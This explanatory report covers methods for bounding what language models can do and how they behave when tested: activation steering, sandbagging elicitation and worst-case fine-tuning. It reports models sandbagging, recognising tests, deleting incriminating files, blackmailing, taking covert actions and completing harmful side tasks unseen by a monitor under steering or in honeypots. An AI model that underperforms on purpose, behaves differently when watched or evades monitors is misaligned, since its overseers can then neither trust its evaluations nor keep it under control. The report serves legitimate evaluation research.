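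Models that sandbag because they are told to may be even less representative. When Cacioli told Llama-3-8B to underperform on questions with ten options, it chose option E about half the time. After Cacioli reordered the options, the model was right on 72.1% of questions where the correct answer was E, but on only 4.3% where it was A. It seems to have simply favored option E, whereas a more capable model might identify the correct answer and then choose another. An activation change that removes the preference for E would not necessarily work on such a model.

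Testing an attack on an unrepresentative sandbagging mechanism can make the attack look better or worse than it is. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, the activation direction that restored the models' capabilities could also detect sandbagging across datasets, but not across sandbagging mechanisms. A method calibrated on one mechanism may therefore fail on another. An attack could also do worse on models deliberately made to sandbag than on models that sandbag on their own, particularly if researchers have hardened the former with circuit breaking.

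The choice of subject also matters. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. Training Oak on a reasoning task improved its reasoning by seven points but did not improve its hacking, the only task on which it was sandbagging. A perturbation fitted to harmless questions could fail in the same way. If the model already answers those questions normally, the search has no underperformance to correct and may never find the change that would restore performance on the dangerous subject.

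Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, but a future model that reasons before answering might decide during a test whether to do so. Such a model could be easier to catch, because its written reasoning might reveal the plan. But its full ability could be harder to elicit, because a model that reconsiders at each step could start sandbagging again after an activation change had stopped it. Most successes with activation changes so far involve short or multiple-choice answers. Calibrating the method for long tasks would require models deliberately trained to sandbag that can resume underperforming partway through an answer.

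## How activation access is used in testing deployed models

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has responded by repeating tests while steering the model's activations to reduce that recognition. Most of these experiments measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

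Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a test with 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model a motive and an apparently unobserved opportunity to do something unethical. In one, incriminating files will soon be discovered, and a maintenance window lets the model delete them without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing unethical in any of the 100 scenarios, but in more than 80 it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

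The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one describing an AI being tested and one describing an AI having a conversation. The researchers then steered the model away from each vector at every token position.

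All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Most left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Steering along ten random features of the same size as the awareness features produced no misaligned actions. One of the vectors led the model to delete the files in the scenario that included them.

Mishra and colleagues mention an 8% misalignment rate under one steering vector, but they cite the card for the earlier Claude 4 models. The figure comes from this honeypot test and is the highest of 14 results. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. With only 100 scenarios, an 8% result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%, so the difference between the two models could easily be chance.

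The effect of steering also varied between tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions testing | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It does not present the 8–9% figure as a bound, and the figure would be a poor one because the researchers did not search for the vector that would cause the most misbehaviour. They adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to get visible effects without garbled answers.

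The figure could also be too high as an estimate of behaviour in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning, or that a vector may combine test awareness with a tendency to behave ethically. The random features help rule out general damage, but they are a matched control for only ten of the vectors, because the researchers did not scale the other four to the same size.

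The honeypots measure what the model does without being asked, so the prompt ceiling, P, is not the relevant quantity for this test. An attacker who could choose the prompt might simply tell the model to delete the files.

### Steering Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar experiment with four contrastive vectors, applied at all layers at once. The researchers set the strength at about a tenth of the average size of the middle layer's activations, roughly the highest strength that didn't make the model's output strange. As controls, they used vectors made from unrelated sentence pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

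An automated auditor then put the model through a wide range of simulated situations. Steering away from "testing" and towards "conversation" moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The steered model behaved worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 but better than Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing for crimes, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector.

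Steering did not fully remove the model's awareness that it might be in a test. The model almost stopped mentioning the possibility, but the researchers also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript. The descriptions still showed signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. Some of these may be false positives, since one suggestive description among the 50 was enough for a transcript to count. Still, we can't infer from the near-zero blackmail rate how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

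In one experiment that measured ability, the researchers steered Opus 4.6 on two parts of LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical biology, using the awareness vectors and two vectors related to refusal. None significantly changed its score. Anthropic reasonably takes this as a lack of evidence for sandbagging, but the card does not report whether the same vectors recover known hidden abilities. The steered score was also almost the same as the ordinary score, so if an evaluator treated it as a ceiling, a prompt that helped the model even slightly would exceed it.

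Anthropic also looked for sandbagging by comparing copies of the model saved at different points in training. On eight of about 200 dangerous-capability tasks, a later copy did markedly worse than an earlier one. Refusals and other ordinary causes explained six of these drops. The researchers had no clear explanation for the other two, which were on tasks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. An activation attack would have been more useful on those two tasks than on LAB-Bench, which Anthropic's safety policy does not require.

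The card uses the phrase "approximate upper bound" for an experiment without steering. Opus 4.6 had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and 46% when it had a private scratchpad for planning. Anthropic treats the 46% as approximately the best the model could do. This resembles a relaxation, because the scratchpad gives the model an extra option it can ignore.

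### Do the vectors suppress what their labels suggest?

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of steering on a model that the researchers had trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model behave during an evaluation as it would in deployment.

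Anthropic built two of its four Opus 4.6 vectors from prompts used in that work. But a different vector, the contrast between testing and conversation, had the largest effect in the audits. Success with type hints is also limited evidence about dangerous abilities, because a model needs no hidden skill to leave out a type hint.

A more serious doubt comes from a replication by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which steered GLM-5, a large open-weight model, in a scenario where it can blackmail someone. According to Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, some unrelated vectors changed the blackmail rate as much as the awareness vectors did. One came from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. Steering towards "bottom" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top" led the model to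 mention that it was being evaluated and not to blackmail anyone. Stronger steering did not always have a larger effect.

This makes it harder to attribute a change in behaviour to test awareness. The few control vectors tried in the Opus 4.6 audits had small effects, which is some reassurance, but another unrelated vector might have had a large effect. The UK team still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably revealing real changes in response to being tested.

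The vector's meaning matters less when the tester wants to bound a model's ability. If the book-shelf vector raised the model's score on held-out biology questions, the tester would have found an ability that ordinary prompts missed. The tester should therefore include unrelated vectors in the search and report the highest score. A tester who wants to know how the model would behave in deployment can't do this, because the vector that produces the most harmful behavior may be the one that disrupts the model most.

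### Worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI came closer to measuring a ceiling before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model using reinforcement learning with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges with coding tools.

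The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" capability level in both areas. The fine-tuned model may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This weight attack differs from Anthropic's steering in purpose and effort. OpenAI trained the model to do well on dangerous tasks, whereas Anthropic derived its vectors from prompts about testing, fiction or refusal. The attack also models a direct threat, since anyone who downloads gpt-oss can fine-tune it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI ran the tests with its own advanced training system, and its Safety Advisory Group reviewed them and concluded that the larger model did not reach the High level.

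Even so, the result is not a guaranteed maximum, because somebody may find a better way to train the model. It may be a cautious estimate, since few attackers could match OpenAI's resources and expertise. But that argument weakens as training methods improve, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

Using the same procedure on a closed model would require a further argument that the score after training reflects what prompts can elicit. The score could be too high, if the training teaches new skills, or too low, as when the Cascade attack beat fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' refusal tests. Wallace and colleagues did not need this argument, because they were estimating what people could do with the weights.

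### What the evidence would have to support

Testing before release matters more if models are hard to monitor afterwards. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening. But if a model often recognises when it is being tested, even many tests may provide little evidence of how it will behave after release.

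Sonnet 4.5 did nothing unethical in 100 honeypot runs, but it mentioned a test in more than 80 of them. If only the other runs count, even 20 clean ones would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a misbehaviour rate of up to 14%. To lower that limit to 5%, the tester would need 59 clean runs in which the model doesn't mention a test, or about 300 runs in total. On the research sabotage test, the model mentioned testing in all 50 runs, so none would count. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's internal measurements found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in only 0.8%.

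Steering is attractive because it could make every run informative. But to treat the result as an upper bound on misbehaviour in deployment, the tester would have to show that the steered model is no more suspicious than it would be in deployment, and that steering does not improve its behaviour for some other reason. The oracle's results on Opus 4.6 count against the first condition. Steering could also make the test overstate misbehaviour, because Anthropic notes that the model may use suspicion of a test to recognise real attempts at misuse.

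Testers can also change the text instead of the activations. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research removed thoughts about being tested from the written reasoning of the model o3, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Testers can also make the test more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work inside an AI company that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Neither approach requires the tester to decide which vector represents awareness, though the first requires access to the model's reasoning.

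A developer's case for safety can also depend on what a model can do. Partly because of the monitoring test described above, Anthropic believes that Opus 4.6 probably can't carry out significant subtle sabotage without often giving itself away. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 using both its own measurements of the model's abilities on software tasks and public and private evidence from Anthropic.

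If a model is thought safe mainly because its ability is limited, underestimating that ability is a serious error, so a conservative bound would be most valuable in this case. The steering experiments in Anthropic's two cards help little, because nearly all of them measure misbehaviour, and the biology test involved no search for a higher score.

### Writing a defensible claim

An evaluator who wants to present an activation score as a ceiling should report enough detail for readers to judge whether the score could be too low. The last column of the table compares these requirements with Anthropic's steered biology test on Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not claim a ceiling, so the gaps are not faults in its work, but they show how much more such a claim would require.

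| Part of the claim | What to state | Steered biology test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The prompts, tools and conversations that the ceiling covers | None stated |
| Layer | Where the attack enters the model | All layers |
| Positions | Whether it changes the introduction, the question, the answer or all of them | Not specified |
| Norm limit | The largest change allowed, compared with the changes known prompts cause | About a tenth of typical activation size, with no comparison to prompts |
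| Search effort | Number of searches, steps and different objectives | Six fixed vectors |
| Held-out tasks | Scores on questions the search did not use | Awareness vectors came from other texts |
| Planted abilities | How often the same attack recovers abilities known to be there | None reported |

The limit on the norm of activation changes needs a justification. Anthropic chose its limit to keep the model's output normal. This is sensible for measuring behaviour, but it doesn't ensure that the permitted changes include those a strong prompt would cause.

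Suppose a closed model scores 32% on a four-option biology test with ordinary prompts. An evaluator wants to bound the highest score it could reach with any fixed 200-token introduction and no tools or documents. They put 200 free embeddings before the question and optimise them, within a limit large enough to include the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. They run 50 searches with several objectives on 300 questions and choose the best result, which scores 41% on 500 new questions. A similar model that never learned biology stays near 25% under the same procedure.

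The evaluator also tests the procedure on 60 copies of the model, each independently locked with a password. In 57 of them, the procedure recovers at least 90% of the hidden performance. If it also recovered 90% in the real test, the nine-point gain would mean that ten points were hidden and that the model's full score is 42%. With three failures in 60, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%.

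The evaluator could then write that the ceiling for such introductions is probably about 42%, and that the procedure may miss up to one in eight hidden abilities like the planted ones. This claim is weaker than "no prompt can exceed 42%", but a decision-maker can use it. The margin is too small if extra safeguards are required above 43%, and more reassuring if the threshold is 60%, though the procedure may still have missed an ability. The claim does not cover introductions written separately for each question, and extending it to tasks with long answers would require another test.

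The evaluator should also publish the best prompt's score and the results of any fine-tuning. If a later prompt scores 45%, readers will know the procedure failed, and the evaluator can look for the reason before using the procedure on another model.

### Access for outside testers

Outside testers could check claims like this, but they usually can't see or change a closed model's activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the organisation AVERI, argues that outside testers should at least be able to access the model's raw reasoning and intermediate activations, fine-tune it, and test versions with fewer safeguards. The paper's general principle is that they should have whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that an alternative is as good. For example, if a developer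 steers a model in its own tests, outside testers should be able to steer it too.

Apollo tests models for developers, so it would benefit from these changes, but the GLM-5 experiment supports its case. UK AISI could try many more control vectors because the model's weights were public. With a closed model, an outsider who doubts a developer's controls has to ask the developer to run more.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires testing methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, including by sandbagging. Apollo Research points out that, under the code, adequate access for a developer's own evaluators already includes activations and gradients where appropriate. Apollo wants official guidance to clarify what access outside evaluators should receive.

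A steering service that offers only the developer's vectors would let outsiders repeat a test of awareness, but not search for an upper bound on what prompts can elicit. For that search, they need to choose the layers and positions themselves, and they need either gradients or enough computing time to search without them. They also need fine-tuning access to make locked copies for calibration. Developers could provide all of this without handing over the weights. Apollo suggests that testers could work in isolated environments to protect the developer's intellectual property, though these environments still need to be built.

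One objection to wider access is that people may misread the results. Mishra and colleagues warn that success with steering does not imply success with prompts. An outside tester who announced that a model "fails 90% of the time" under an activation attack could mislead the public and push the developer to work on the wrong defence.

This is a good reason to report white-box and prompt results separately, as they recommend, but not to withhold access. Developers already run these tests, and if outsiders have no access, only developers can check whether a change in behaviour comes from a real weakness or from a badly chosen vector. A tester who finds a high activation score can search for a prompt that has a similar effect and report both numbers, along with how hard they searched.
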